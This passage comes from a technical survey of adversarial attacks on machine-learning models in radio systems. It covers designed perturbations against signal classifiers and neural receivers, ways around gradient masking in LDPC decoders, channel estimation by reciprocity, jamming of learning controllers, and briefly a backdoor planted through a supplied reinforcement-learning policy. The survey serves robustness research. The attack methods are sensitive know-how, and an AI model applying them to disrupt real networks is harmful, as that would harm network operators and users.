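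Flowers and colleagues tested a frequency offset of 0.1% of the sample rate, which rotates the signal's phase by 46 degrees over 128 samples. With this offset, the classifier's accuracy under attack rose by about ten percentage points. Their perturbation travelled with the legitimate signal, so the offset rotated both together. An attacker using a separate transmitter would also have to deal with the perturbation rotating relative to the legitimate signal.

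Timing errors have a similar effect. When Flowers and colleagues shifted the window of samples by four samples, or half a symbol in their signals, the classifier's accuracy under one of their attacks rose by 20 points. In Wi-Fi and 5G, which divide the data among many narrow frequencies called subcarriers, a delay shifts the phase of each subcarrier by a different amount. A delay of 50 nanoseconds shifts two subcarriers 10 MHz apart by half a cycle relative to each other, so if the perturbation arrives as planned on one, it arrives reversed on the other.

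### Distance

In free space, a signal spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the attacker's distance from the receiver cuts the received power to a quarter, a loss of 6 dB. Buildings and the ground usually make the loss greater. Kim and colleagues chose an exponent of 2.7, compared with 2 for free space, to represent urban mobile radio. Applied to power in the usual way, this means a loss of about 8 dB each time the distance doubles.

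If the attacker and the legitimate transmitter have equal power and are the same distance from the receiver, the perturbation-to-signal ratio in free space is 0 dB. If the attacker is ten times as far away, the ratio is −20 dB. An attack that succeeds at −20 dB in an experiment could therefore correspond to a weak transmitter nearby or a strong one far away. An attacker who controls only their own power doesn't know which ratio they will achieve.

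Amplitude in free space is inversely proportional to distance, so the 16-fold advantage in the linear example would let an attacker with a designed signal stand 16 times as far away as a jammer with the same power. The 8 dB advantage that Flowers and colleagues measured with direct access would allow about 2.5 times the distance. An attacker who is much closer to the receiver than the legitimate transmitter is may have enough spare power for noise to work. A designed signal is most useful to an attacker who is far away, has little power, or wants to avoid notice.

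### Universal perturbations

Universal perturbations, introduced earlier, suit an attacker who can't know the input. To compute one for radio, the attacker maximises

the average of L(h x + T(d) + n, c), with the power of d limited

over many legitimate signals x, channels h and transformations T. Here T stands for whatever may happen to the attacker's signal on the way, such as a delay or a turn in phase, and c is still the correct answer. The attacker can do this calculation in advance.

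Sadeghi and Larsson found a quick way to compute a universal perturbation for a modulation classifier. They calculated the gradient of the loss for each of 50 signals, scaled the gradients to the same length, and used principal component analysis to extract the direction they had most in common. The perturbation is this direction, scaled to the permitted power. The calculation took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an earlier method from image research. When the perturbation had a tenth of the signal's power, the classifier's accuracy fell by half. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* still used the method as one of its test attacks in 2025.

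These perturbations also tolerated errors in timing. Sadeghi and Larsson shifted one by a random number of samples, wrapping the end around to the beginning, and it did nearly as much damage as before. A shift of only four samples weakened the perturbations of Flowers and colleagues, but they had computed each one for a particular signal. A pattern common to many signals probably depends less on exactly where each symbol begins. Sadeghi and Larsson did not rotate the phase or include the attacker's channel, so their result shows only that the perturbation tolerates delays.

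Liu and colleagues included more of the physical effects. Their procedure is projected gradient descent with added averaging. At each step, it makes several copies of the perturbation, each with its own random phase, delay and noise. It then adds every copy to every recorded input in a batch and follows the gradient of the average loss. The final perturbation works reasonably well in many cases, though it is not the best for any one of them.

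They tested the attack on a model that predicts the state of a radio channel, and measured the damage by how far the prediction's signal-to-noise ratio fell. In simulation, a perturbation computed for the exact input lowered the ratio by 10.97 dB. The universal perturbation, which doesn't require knowing the input, lowered it by 7.77 dB at the same amplitude limit. Not knowing the input therefore reduced the damage by 3.2 dB, a substantial loss, but most of the effect remained.

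Not knowing its own channel tends to hurt an attacker more than not knowing the input. Kim and colleagues applied the same averaging approach to channels. They drew many random channels, computed a perturbation for each, and extracted the common direction. An attacker who knew the exact channel but not the input did better than one who knew the input but only the channel's distribution. This is expected from the phase calculation, because averaging over all possible phases removes the first-order effect of any perturbation. Gradients for different signals can share a direction, so a useful perturbation can remain after averaging over signals.

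A single transmission also reaches every receiver in range, each through a different channel. Kim and colleagues found that a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second. To fool both, the attacker had to account for both channels when computing the perturbation. An attacker therefore needs more information to fool a whole network than to fool one receiver, but can also use the differences between channels to fool one receiver without affecting its neighbours.

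### Estimating the attacker's own channel

The attacker can't directly measure g, the channel from the attacker to the receiver, because only the receiver can observe what arrives there. But radio waves follow the same paths in both directions, a property called reciprocity. If the receiver also transmits, the attacker can estimate the channel in the opposite direction from a known part of the receiver's signal and use that as an estimate of g.

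Liu and colleagues did this with the beacons a Wi-Fi router regularly sends. They had to correct for the difference in transmit power between the router and their own equipment, and they suggest that an attacker could find the router's power in public regulatory filings. Even with this estimate, the overall phase and the delay remain unknown because the clocks still differ, so the perturbation has to work for many values of both.

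An attacker who knows g makes better use of limited power by multiplying the ideal perturbation by g, with the phase reversed, than by dividing by it. Dividing lets the channel turn the transmitted signal back into the ideal one, but Kim and colleagues found it a poor use of power. Suppose two parts of the signal matter equally to the model, and the channel passes the first at full amplitude but the second at a tenth. Dividing gives the second part 10 times the amplitude of the first, and therefore 100 times the power, most of which is lost on the way. Multiplying gives most of the power to the first part and produces five times the first-order effect for the same transmitted power.

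The benefit of estimating the channel depends on the target. When Liu and colleagues left their attacker's channel out of the calculation, the damage to the channel-prediction model fell by 59.5%. Leaving out the unknown phase and delay reduced the damage by only 7.5%, perhaps because the target already corrects for some clock errors. For a model that locates devices from signals at four routers, ignoring the phase and delay reduced the attack's effect by 73.4%, more than ignoring the channel did. The researchers attribute this to timing errors doing more harm to an attack that must reach several routers at once.

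An attacker can use reciprocity only if the target transmits on the same frequency on which it listens. Many modulation classifiers used for surveillance run on receivers that never transmit, so the attacker has no signal to measure. Wi-Fi devices send and receive on the same frequency, but many mobile networks use separate frequencies for the two directions, and the channel differs between them. Liu and colleagues attacked a model meant for such mobile networks, but they tested the attack on a Wi-Fi router. In a mobile network with separate frequencies, their attacker would need another way to estimate g.

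The estimate also goes out of date. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 centimetres, so changing a path's length by 1.5 centimetres shifts its phase by 90 degrees. At walking speed this takes about a hundredth of a second. Liu and colleagues' computer took 13 seconds on average to generate a perturbation, so the attack suits a room where little moves.

*Intelligent Disruption* (2026) points out that most studies of learned radio links still ignore the attacker's channel, although fading on it can greatly weaken the attack. It proposes training a neural network in advance to generate perturbations from channel information. When the channel changes, the attacker still needs a new estimate of it, but the network can then generate a new perturbation without repeating the slow optimisation.

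### What counts as a small change

In image research, a perturbation counts as small if people can't see it. In text, an altered sentence should keep its meaning, although jailbreaks usually have no such limit. Neither test makes sense for radio, because nobody looks at the samples. Radio researchers use three other tests, and an attack can pass one but fail the other two.

The simplest criterion for a stealthy attack is low power relative to the legitimate signal. This measures how much power the attacker has to transmit, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone would notice.

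Another test is whether the perturbation is below the noise floor, the background noise that the receiver hears anyway. Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation imperceptible if it has no more power than the noise. In decibels,

perturbation-to-noise ratio = perturbation-to-signal ratio + signal-to-noise ratio

A perturbation has to be weaker to stay hidden when reception is better. If the signal is 10 dB above the noise, a perturbation 20 dB below the signal is 10 dB below the noise and hard to spot. If the signal is 30 dB above the noise, the same perturbation is 10 dB above the noise.

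Whether an attack is visible depends on more than its power. In a perturbed BPSK signal plotted by Flowers and colleagues, the box-shaped perturbation was hard to see in the I samples, which carry the data, but easy to identify in the Q samples. A defender could also look at the spectrum, but Adesina and colleagues mention attacks designed to preserve its shape.

The third test is whether the message still gets through. A transmitter that hides its modulation from an eavesdropper has to pass it, since its own receiver must read the data. In one of Flowers and colleagues' simulations, a BPSK transmitter needed about 2 dB more power to keep the same bit error rate while misleading the eavesdropper. Restuccia and colleagues apply the test to hostile jammers too, because a receiver that gets too many wrong bits may notice the attack and switch to another frequency. An attacker who wants to interrupt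 service may not care about corrupted data or being noticed.

In a physical plant, an attacker may control only some of the sensors, and the false readings have to be consistent with the others. If a tank's level appears to fall while its inlet is open and its outlet is shut, an operator may notice or an alarm may go off. The table compares typical cases.

| | Access to input | View of output | Budget | Measure of success | Feedback to later inputs |
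|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Edit pixels, or change what the camera sees | Often direct, by query | Change too small to see | Wrong class or missed object | Usually none |
| Text | Write a prompt, or a document the model will read | Often direct | Same meaning, or no limit | Wrong label or forbidden answer | Within a conversation |
| Radio | Add a signal through a channel | Indirect, for example from acknowledgements | Low power, intact message, or below the noise | Wrong class, lost data blocks or lower throughput | None for most classifiers, strong for controllers |
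| Physical plants | Falsify sensor readings or disturb the process | Indirect, from valves, motors and the process itself | Consistent readings that raise no alarm | Damage, danger or lost production | Continuous |

Limits on the attacker don't necessarily make a model safe. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, tested this on models that detect attacks in computer network traffic. An attacker can't control some features, such as a message's round-trip time, and must keep others consistent, such as the protocol and port number. Attacks that obeyed these rules still caused errors in more than 95% of cases. Even an attacker who could change only five randomly chosen features succeeded about half the time. But these attackers could set the permitted features exactly, which a radio attacker often can't do. The resulting uncertainty may protect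 a model more than fixed rules do.

### An open medium and an unpredictable channel

Researchers disagree about whether the physics of radio helps or hinders an attacker. Sagduyu and colleagues stress that the medium is open, so anyone in range can transmit to the model without an account or permission, and an operator can't shut out strangers' signals without also shutting out customers'. Listening is even easier, because an attacker can record signals to train a surrogate model without leaving a trace. By contrast, a company that offers an image classifier online can limit the number of queries and block suspicious users.

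Liu and colleagues describe the unknown channel and the lack of synchronisation as natural protection, although they show that an attack can partly overcome it. The attacker also has to be close enough for the signal to reach the target, whereas someone attacking an online model can be in any country. Transmitting gives the operator a chance to locate the attacker.

Transmitting over the air makes some attacks easier and others harder. An attacker who wants to make an idle band look busy needs enough power at the right moment, and phase hardly matters if the model uses only received power. The open medium helps this attacker a great deal, and the channel is only a minor obstacle. An attacker who wants to make a model mistake one modulation scheme for another, using a signal weaker than the noise, has to control the phase of that signal when it reaches the receiver. The channel is a serious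 obstacle to this, especially if the target is silent or moving.

The protection also depends on how often the attack has to succeed. When a device checks identities, accepting even one impostor may cause harm, so an attacker can keep trying until the phase happens to be right. An attacker who wants to keep a link's throughput low has to succeed much of the time. In a network whose controller learns from its results, even occasional successes may influence later decisions.

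## Simulated attacks on signal classifiers and receivers

A simulation can give an attacker advantages that a real radio channel takes away, including exact timing, a known phase and a copy of the target model. Researchers can remove these advantages one at a time and measure how much each one helped the attack. They first attacked modulation classifiers, and more recently have attacked receivers and whole learned links, where an error means lost data instead of a wrong label.

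### The first simulations

In 2018, Sadeghi and Larsson gave their attacker all of these advantages and added the perturbation directly to the classifier's input. For each signal, their algorithm computed a gradient towards every wrong answer, found the shortest step along each gradient that changed the classifier's output, and kept the shortest of these. A perturbation about as strong as the background noise was enough to make the classifier wrong every time. Their universal perturbation was weaker, as the previous section described, but one computed on a surrogate with a different structure did almost as much damage as one computed on the target itself. However, the attacker had the target's training data, which would be hard to get in practice.

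A year later, Flowers and colleagues examined whether a message can still be received correctly when the transmitter hides its modulation scheme from an eavesdropper. The eavesdropper's accuracy in identifying the scheme fell below 20%, but QPSK needed 4 dB more power to keep the same bit error rate, and BPSK needed about 2 dB more.

The perturbation power needed to change the classifier's answer varied a lot between signals. The classifier mislabeled one 16-QAM signal when the perturbation had only about 0.1% of the signal's power, but mislabeled a BPSK signal only at about 3%. More power did not always help the attacker, and at the highest power the classifier again came close to the right answer for the 16-QAM signal. Random noise with half the perturbation's power restored the correct answer for the BPSK signal on average, but not for the other three signals examined.

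Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a separate channel for the attacker's signal, with random fading, loss over distance and shadowing by obstacles. Perturbations designed without accounting for this channel failed at low power. The channel was the main reason, since the classifier and dataset were the same ones Sadeghi and Larsson used. Kim and colleagues still assumed that the perturbation arrives exactly in step with the legitimate signal.

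In 2021, Bahramali and colleagues trained a neural network to generate perturbations, so the attacker did not need to know the signal in advance. They also required the perturbations to resemble natural noise and resist removal by the receiver. Their targets included a modulation classifier, a channel estimator and an end-to-end learned link.

The first three of these studies relied mainly on one small network design and one simulated dataset, so they are strong evidence that this classifier is easy to fool but weaker evidence about classifiers in general. A wrong modulation label also doesn't necessarily cause data loss. To destroy data, an attack usually has to cause more errors than the receiver's error correction can fix.

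### A neural receiver that seemed robust

Adesina and colleagues noted in their review that error correction may reduce an attack's effect. Saini and colleagues tested this for neural receivers in a simulated 5G uplink, the link from a phone to a base station. They attacked two published designs, the Sionna NeuralReceiver (4.86 million parameters) and a reduced version of DeepRx (0.64 million). The transmitter used QPSK and protected the data with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, the type that 5G uses for user data.

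The code turns each block of 1,392 data bits into 2,784 transmitted bits and requires certain small groups of these bits to contain an even number of ones. The decoder improves the neural receiver's log-likelihood ratios over ten rounds of belief propagation. In each round, for each bit in a group, it uses the other bits to work out what that bit should be and how certain that is, and adjusts the bit's ratio accordingly. The signs of the final ratios give the decoded bits.

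Saini and colleagues tried the obvious attack, which follows the gradient of the loss on the decoded data bits back through all ten decoding rounds and the neural receiver. With 100 steps of projected gradient descent, it did hardly more damage than random noise of equal power. Neither raised the block error rate at −8 dB or below, and both caused errors in nearly every block at 0 dB.

Knowing the receiver gave the attacker almost no advantage, but this may be due to gradient masking. A single gradient step did as much damage as 100 steps, whereas 100 small steps normally do better than one large one when gradients are informative.

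### How the decoder hides the gradient

Suppose a group has three bits, and the ratios for two of them are a and b. The decoder computes the ratio for the third as

2 · tanh⁻¹( tanh(a/2) · tanh(b/2) )

The function tanh rises steeply near zero and then flattens towards 1. Its value is 0.964 at 2 and 0.9999 at 5. Engineers call the flat part saturation. If a is 10 and b is 4, the formula gives just under 4, and increasing a to 11 changes the result by less than 0.002. This is sensible for a decoder, because its conclusion about the third bit can't be more certain than the less certain of the other two. But it leaves the attacker with a slope of only about 0.0025 with respect to a.

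In these simulations the signal was strong, so many of the ratios entering the decoder were large. To find the gradient, a computer works backwards from the decoder's last round to its first, multiplying by the slopes in each round. After several rounds of small slopes, the gradient is close to zero.

Saini and colleagues measured the gradient after each decoding round to find where it was lost. For the NeuralReceiver, the gradient of the error after the first round was about 10⁻³. Each further round reduced it by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and by the fifth it was 10⁻⁷, the same as for the end-to-end loss. For DeepRx, it fell to 10⁻⁹ by the fourth round. A loss defined on the ratios before they enter the decoder had a gradient of about 10⁻³ for both receivers. The two networks are very different, so the decoder is probably the common cause.

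Much of a gradient as small as 10⁻⁷ may be rounding error, because 10⁻⁷ is about the relative precision of 32-bit arithmetic. The attack rescales every gradient to a fixed length, so the small size would not matter if the direction were right, but rescaling also enlarges the rounding error.

The decoder's formula may not be the only cause. The end-to-end loss is cross-entropy, which also flattens when the decoder is confident and correct. For a bit with a ratio of 16 in the right direction, its slope is about e⁻¹⁶, or 10⁻⁷, and ratios typically grow from round to round as decoding succeeds. Every loss whose gradient vanished in these measurements was a cross-entropy, while the one that bypassed the decoder used a different formula. Applying that formula to the decoder's output could separate the two explanations. Either way, the tiny gradient comes from how the attack measures error and is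 not evidence that the receiver is hard to fool.

### Two attacks that get around the problem

Saini and colleagues replaced the end-to-end loss with two alternatives. The first sums the cross-entropy after each of the ten rounds. The gradients from the later rounds still vanish, but those from the early rounds pass through little or none of the saturated region and dominate the sum. Other researchers had introduced this kind of loss to train neural decoders, which have the same problem with vanishing gradients.

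The second loss stops before the decoder. It is the average, over all transmitted bits, of

max(0, 2 − s · ℓ)

where ℓ is the ratio that the neural receiver gives for a bit, and s is +1 or −1, whichever is the bit's correct sign. A bit with the correct sign and a ratio of 5 adds nothing. A correct bit with a ratio of 1.5 adds 0.5, and a wrong bit with a ratio of 1 adds 3. The attack therefore concentrates on bits that are already wrong or only weakly right, and makes the decoder's input so poor that decoding fails.

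When the researchers tested each perturbation on the channel they had designed it for, both attacks destroyed practically every block, even at −12 dB. They then applied the perturbations to new channels, which is closer to what an attacker could do. On the NeuralReceiver, the attack on the decoder's input destroyed half the blocks at −10 dB, the round-by-round attack did so at −5 dB, and random noise did so at −1.5 dB.

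Over a range of moderate powers, the two attacks caused between ten and ten thousand times as many block errors as noise of the same power. The largest difference was on DeepRx at −8 dB, where the attack on the decoder's input destroyed 29% of blocks. The difference in power is less dramatic. To make half the blocks fail, the better attack needs 8.5 dB less power than noise, a factor of about 7. An LDPC code corrects nearly everything up to a certain level of interference and then fails abruptly, so a moderate difference in power can determine whether almost no blocks fail or many do.

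The attack on the decoder's input also transferred better than the other one, probably because it put most of its power into the time slots that carry pilots, whose positions stay the same when the channel changes. The attacker had no information about where the pilots were. Conventional receivers also depend on pilots, and Saini and colleagues attacked only neural ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the neural network made the link more vulnerable.

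They also explain that an attacker could not simply transmit these perturbations, because the channel from a real transmitter to the two antennas limits which combinations of numbers can arrive, while the simulated attacker sets every number freely. The receiver might also estimate the attacker's channel and use the estimate against the attack. Timing and frequency were perfect in the simulation, and the attacker knew all the receiver's parameters, even in the tests on new channels.

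For the same-channel results, the researchers computed each perturbation for the exact data, channel and noise on which they then tested it. No attacker could know the noise in advance, because it doesn't exist until the signal arrives at the receiver.

### Learned image transmission compared with conventional coding

In *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a learned system with no separate error-correcting code. One network turns an image directly into radio symbols, and another turns the received symbols back into an image. This approach is called semantic communication because it aims to preserve the content that matters for a task rather than every bit. Such systems were usually expected to be more fragile than conventional ones because they depend entirely on neural networks.

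The researchers first derived a minimum for the attacker's power. Let D₀ be the average squared error of the reconstructed image without an attack, D₁ the error the attacker wants to cause, and ρ the power of the attacker's signal at the receiver. G is the decoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the decoder can magnify a change in its input. Then

ρ ≥ (√D₁ − √D₀)² / G²

Without an attack, the reconstruction is √D₀ away from the original image. The attacker moves the decoder's input by √ρ, which moves the reconstruction by at most G√ρ. Even if the reconstruction moves directly away from the original, its new distance is at most √D₀ + G√ρ. This has to reach √D₁, and solving for ρ gives the bound. Zhang and colleagues use an approximation for small perturbations in their derivation, but it isn't necessary here.

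For example, let D₀ = 0.01 and D₁ = 0.09, so the attacker must increase the distance from 0.1 to 0.3. If G = 2, the attacker needs a power of at least 0.2²/2² = 0.01. Halving G to 1 quadruples this minimum to 0.04.

Training with noise may lower G. The decoder receives symbols with random noise added, and the training algorithm adjusts the decoder's parameters to reduce error in the reconstructed image. A decoder that magnifies small changes in its input also magnifies the noise, which makes the image worse. Training therefore favours decoders that respond weakly to small changes, including those an attacker makes. An ordinary image classifier gets no such training unless its designers add noise.

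However, noisy training reduces the average magnification, while G is the largest magnification in any direction. Random noise spreads its power over all directions (768 in the image experiment), but an attacker can concentrate its power in one. Suppose a decoder magnifies by 1 in every direction. If the magnification in one direction rises to 10, the error from noise grows by only 13%, which training might barely correct. But G rises from 1 to 10, so the minimum attack power falls by a factor of 100. The researchers prove that a small G keeps the error from noise low, but it does not follow that a low error from noise guarantees a small G.

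For the conventional system, the derived bound is instead a maximum on the power an attack needs. An attacker can always transmit plain noise, so the best attack needs no more power than noise does. Information theory gives the amount of noise at which a channel can no longer carry enough data for a given image quality. If the learned system's minimum is above the conventional system's maximum, the learned system is certainly more robust. Whether it is depends on the image quality, how strongly the system compresses its data, and G.

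### Measuring the power of the attacks

Zhang and colleagues then simulated attacks on both kinds of system as they sent CIFAR-10 images with the same bandwidth, transmit power and channel. The conventional system compressed each image, protected it with an LDPC code and sent it with QPSK or 16-QAM. The attacker knew everything about both systems, saw the received signal, and had to raise the mean squared error to about 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

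The attack on the learned system repeatedly followed the gradient of the image error until it reached the target. The conventional system needed a different attack, which pushed each received symbol towards the point where its bits become uncertain and gave ten times the usual weight to bits that the code protects poorly. The researchers found these bits by studying the code, for example by looking for groups that overlap in more than one bit.

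At a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 dB, the learned system took about 14 times as much power to disrupt as the conventional system (0.11 against 0.0075, in the study's units). In a second task, in which a phone sent channel state information back to a base station, the learned system took 16 times as much power to disrupt at 10 dB (0.5 against 0.031).

These figures are the lowest powers the researchers found, and a better attack could lower either. The power needed depends heavily on the method. On the conventional system, an attack that learned by trial and error needed about three times the power of one based on the code's structure. On the learned system, an established method from image research needed much more power than the researchers' own attack. If the best attack on the conventional system stays the same, closing the gap for images would require an attack on the learned system that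 needs one-fourteenth of the power.

Defining damage as a target level of squared error also favours the learned system to some extent. When an LDPC code fails, the whole compressed image is usually lost, so the attacker needs only enough power to break the code. A learned system's images get worse gradually, so the attacker has to keep increasing the power until the error reaches the target. Squared error is also a poor measure of changes in an image's meaning. Erasing one pedestrian from a picture might require only a small squared error, and the experiment didn't test such an attack.

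### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies measured different things, although their results seem to conflict. One found a serious weakness in learned receivers, and the other found that a learned system withstands attacks better than a conventional one.

| | Saini and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Neural receiver followed by an LDPC decoder | Learned transmitter and receiver without a separate code |
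| Comparison | Random noise of equal power on the same receiver | A conventional system under an attack designed for it |
| Measure | Share of blocks lost at a given power | Power needed for a given distortion |
| Main result | Half the blocks lost with 8.5 dB less power than noise | 14 times the power for images, 16 times for channel state information |

Both can be right, because a system that takes 14 times as much power to disrupt as a conventional one may still be much easier to disrupt with a designed signal than with noise. A neural receiver that is weak against designed signals may also be no weaker than the conventional receiver it replaces.

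In both studies, the effective attack on a link with an LDPC code made the decoder's input unreliable and did not rely on gradients through the decoder. Zhang and colleagues did this to a link with no neural network, so some of the weakness that Saini and colleagues found may come from the code, which was designed to handle random noise rather than an intelligent attacker.

Neither study compared a neural receiver and a conventional one with the same decoder. That comparison would be the most useful test for a network operator deciding whether to adopt neural receivers. A fair test would use the same data, channel and code for both receivers, and the best known attack on each.

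### Learned end-to-end links

Like Zhang and colleagues, designers of other learned end-to-end links train them with simulated noise. In experiments on links for short messages, designed perturbations still did much more harm than noise, which suggests that noisy training does not make decoders smooth in every direction.

*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) tests links that carry 3, 4 or 6 bits in 5, 7 or 11 complex symbols. Its white-box attack uses a genetic algorithm to find a universal perturbation, meaning a single perturbation that can be applied to any message. The algorithm starts with 100 candidates, some of them computed from gradients, and scores each by the share of messages that the receiver gets wrong. It then combines and randomly alters the candidates and keeps the best, for 250 generations. The score doesn't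 depend on gradients, so gradient masking is less of a problem than it is for projected gradient descent.

At −2 dB, this attack raised the block error rate of the 4-bit link to about 0.2, compared with 0.009 for noise of equal power. At −6 dB, it raised the rate on the 3-bit link to 0.001, about 100 times the 0.00001 caused by noise. It also caused roughly two to six times as many errors as earlier gradient attacks at −2 dB, but took much longer to compute. These perturbations are not tiny, since −2 dB is 63% of the signal's power and −6 dB is 25%.

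The algorithm's own scores greatly overstated the damage. In one test, its best perturbation had a block error rate of 0.68 during the search but only 0.24 on fresh noise, so a study that reported only the search score would have exaggerated the danger nearly threefold. The algorithm tended to select candidates that happened to do well on the noise sampled, because it tested each one with only one sample per message. With ten samples, the score fell to 0.39, but the perturbation was no more effective, with an error rate of 0.25 on fresh noise.

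The researchers then tested a black-box attacker that has no access to the target and never queries it. The attacker knows the number of bits and symbols and the type of channel, and trains surrogate links with the same settings. At −6 dB, a perturbation computed on a single surrogate raised the block error rate from about 0.025 to between 0.074 and 0.087, depending on the target. The rate was highest for a convolutional network, the target least similar to the surrogate.

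At a high signal-to-noise ratio, attacks based on several surrogate models worked better than attacks based on one. In one test, a perturbation based on a single surrogate caused a block error rate below 0.0001. With ten surrogates, the rate was 0.014, and adding four more did not raise it further. Presumably, a perturbation that harms many different models is more likely to harm an unseen one.

The black-box attack also worked under simulated fading, timing errors, frequency offsets and channel-estimation errors. The researchers subtracted the errors that each condition caused without an attack, so that a bad channel would not count as a successful attack. The remaining effect varied widely and became small when the attacker's signal was weak. The simulation included these conditions only as the researchers modeled them.

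*Intelligent Disruption* (2026) also covers a harder case, in which four attackers, each with 16 antennas, target four receivers. Each attacker aims a beam at one receiver, but some of its signal also reaches the others, and the combined leakage could reveal the attack. One neural network therefore uses the receivers' positions to set each attacker's power, and the network described earlier generates the perturbations. In the simulations, this combination had a higher success rate than five other methods, and its results varied less as the channels changed.

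The evidence that the attack is undetectable is weaker. The researchers measured the distance between the received signal with and without the attack, and their method produced the smallest distance. A real receiver can't make this comparison because it never gets the clean version of an attacked signal. A convincing test would run a detector and count how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Only four of the 17 earlier studies the researchers list modelled the attacker's channel.

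### What a simulation with full knowledge can prove

A successful attack in a simulation proves that there is a signal within a certain distance of the normal input that the model gets wrong. This refutes a claim that the model itself is robust, regardless of how radio channels behave. It doesn't prove that anyone can make that signal arrive at the receiver, or show from how far away and at what cost.

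An unsuccessful attack proves much less than a successful one. Saini and colleagues gave an attacker complete knowledge of the receiver and perfect timing, but the standard method did no better than noise until they changed the loss. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* describes its white-box setting as an upper bound on what attackers can do, but the setting is an upper bound only on what they know. The damage it measured is the most that one search method found. A better method could do more damage, just as the genetic algorithm did more than the earlier gradient attacks.

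A mathematical bound can rule out attacks. If an attacker with full knowledge and perfect timing needs at least a certain power to cause a given distortion, then so does an attacker with less knowledge or worse timing. Zhang and colleagues derived a bound of this form. Using it as a guarantee requires a value for G that is certain to be high enough, and a tight value is hard to compute for a large network. A very high estimate of G is safe, but it gives a minimum power too low to offer practical assurance.

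Simulating attacks on two systems under the same ideal conditions helps designers compare them, but the system that looks weaker in simulation could be harder to attack with a real transmitter. This is because full knowledge helps an attacker more against some systems than against others. For example, an attack that depends on the exact phase of every sample loses most of its effect when the attacker doesn't know the phase, while one that disturbs the pilot signals may lose less.

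## Simulated attacks on learned controllers in radio networks

A learned controller's choices affect what it measures next, so one attack can lead to a series of bad decisions. If the controller is still learning, its decisions may stay bad after the attack ends.

### How errors build up and last

Suppose a controller raises the power of a base station's signal to a phone by 1 dB when the phone reports poor reception, and lowers it by 1 dB when the phone reports better reception than it needs. A phone that falsely reports poor reception ten times in a row gets 10 dB more, which is ten times the power, although none of the reports looks unusual. The extra power also interferes with phones in neighbouring cells, which truthfully report poor reception, so their controllers raise the power too. When the false reports stop, the power takes about ten steps to return to normal.

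Feedback can also undo an attack. If a false measurement makes a controller choose a bad beam, the next true measurement shows a weak signal, and the controller can switch back. The attacker therefore has to keep falsifying measurements or pick a moment when one wrong decision does a lot of harm, such as a handover, when a phone moves from one base station to another.

The damage can last longer if the controller learns while it operates. Take an agent that chooses between channels A and B. It values A at 1.0 and B at 0.7, both correctly, and always picks the channel with the higher value. After each transmission it updates the value of the channel it used:

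Q = Q + 0.1 · (r − Q)

This is Q-learning without future rewards. An attacker now jams A, so r = 0. Each jammed transmission reduces the value of A by a tenth, to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and then 0.656. The agent still chooses A after three jammed transmissions and switches to B after the fourth.

Leaving a jammed channel is sensible, but the agent doesn't return when the jamming ends because it updates only the value of the channel it uses. The value of A stays at 0.656, below the 0.7 that B keeps returning. Without exploration, four jammed transmissions reduce the agent's reward by 0.3 per transmission for as long as it operates.

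Exploration limits the damage. If the agent picks a channel at random 5% of the time, it tries A about once in 40 transmissions. The first success raises its estimate of A's value to 0.690 and the second to 0.721, so the agent returns after about 80 transmissions. By then it has lost about 23 units of reward, compared with 4 during the jamming. The attacker can keep the agent away by jamming only these visits to A, about one transmission in 40, but has to notice each visit in time.

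An agent that learns faster is easier to drive away and returns sooner. With a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, one jammed transmission is enough to drive it away, and one success brings it back.

Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, found a similar effect in a more complex system. In network slicing, a base station divides its resource blocks, small units of time and frequency, among requests for different services. A learning agent allocates the blocks and earns a reward for the requests it accepts. The attacker jammed some of the blocks, which lowered the reward. Performance did not recover when the jamming stopped, because the agent had learned from the lower rewards, but the damage isn't necessarily permanent, since Shi and colleagues also measured recovery times. The attack did much more damage than jamming blocks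 at random.

### Ways to reach a controller

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five things an attacker can target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. An attacker with access to the controller's computer could reach all five. The table shows what attackers can do without that access. "Transitions" are how the environment responds to the controller's actions.

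| Entry point | Nearby transmitter | Misreporting phone |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Add energy while the controller senses the band | Send false measurements of its own reception |
| Rewards | Jam data so that transmissions fail | Report failures or poor service that didn't occur |
| Transitions | Occupy channels and cause real interference | Create real demand by requesting service |
| Training data | Influence whatever the network records and later trains on | The same, through false reports |
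| Actions and policy | No direct access | No direct access |

An attacker using a phone has an advantage over one using a transmitter. The network requests measurements from phones and has to trust them to some extent, so a false report arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it, and the attacker doesn't have to account for an unknown phase or channel. However, a phone normally reports only on itself, and the network can identify which subscriber sent the report.

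*On Attacking Future 5G Networks with Adversarial Examples* (2022) considers poisoning through phones possible in theory, but only if the operator's data pipeline has a major flaw, such as training on data from an untrusted source. This is reasonable for a model that engineers train once on checked data, but less convincing for an agent that learns during operation. Every delivered or lost packet is training data for such an agent, so anyone who can jam packets can influence what it learns.

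Operators may also train a controller using policies from other companies. *Fox in the Henhouse* shows that a supplied policy can poison the training data through its ordinary interactions with the environment, without access to the victim's parameters, observations or rewards. With 3% of the data corrupted, the backdoor had a peak success rate above 90% and cut the victim's total reward by 80%. This result is for reinforcement learning in general, and the attack may work better or worse on a radio network.

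### Jamming the sensing period

In 2021, Sagduyu and colleagues simulated a spectrum-sharing attack that takes place just before a controller acts. It targets the classifier, described earlier, that a 5G base station uses to detect whether a band it shares with radar is idle. Without an attack, the classifier recognised every idle period and mistook 5.6% of the busy ones for idle, so the network used every opportunity to transmit and protected 94.4% of the radar's transmissions.

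In each time slot, the network senses the band and the classifier decides whether it is idle. If it is, the base station transmits and the phone acknowledges the data. The attacker listens to the same band and uses the surrogate model described earlier to predict whether an acknowledgement would follow. If the model predicts one, the attacker jams the slot. Only 4.48% of the jamming transmissions were in slots where none would have followed.

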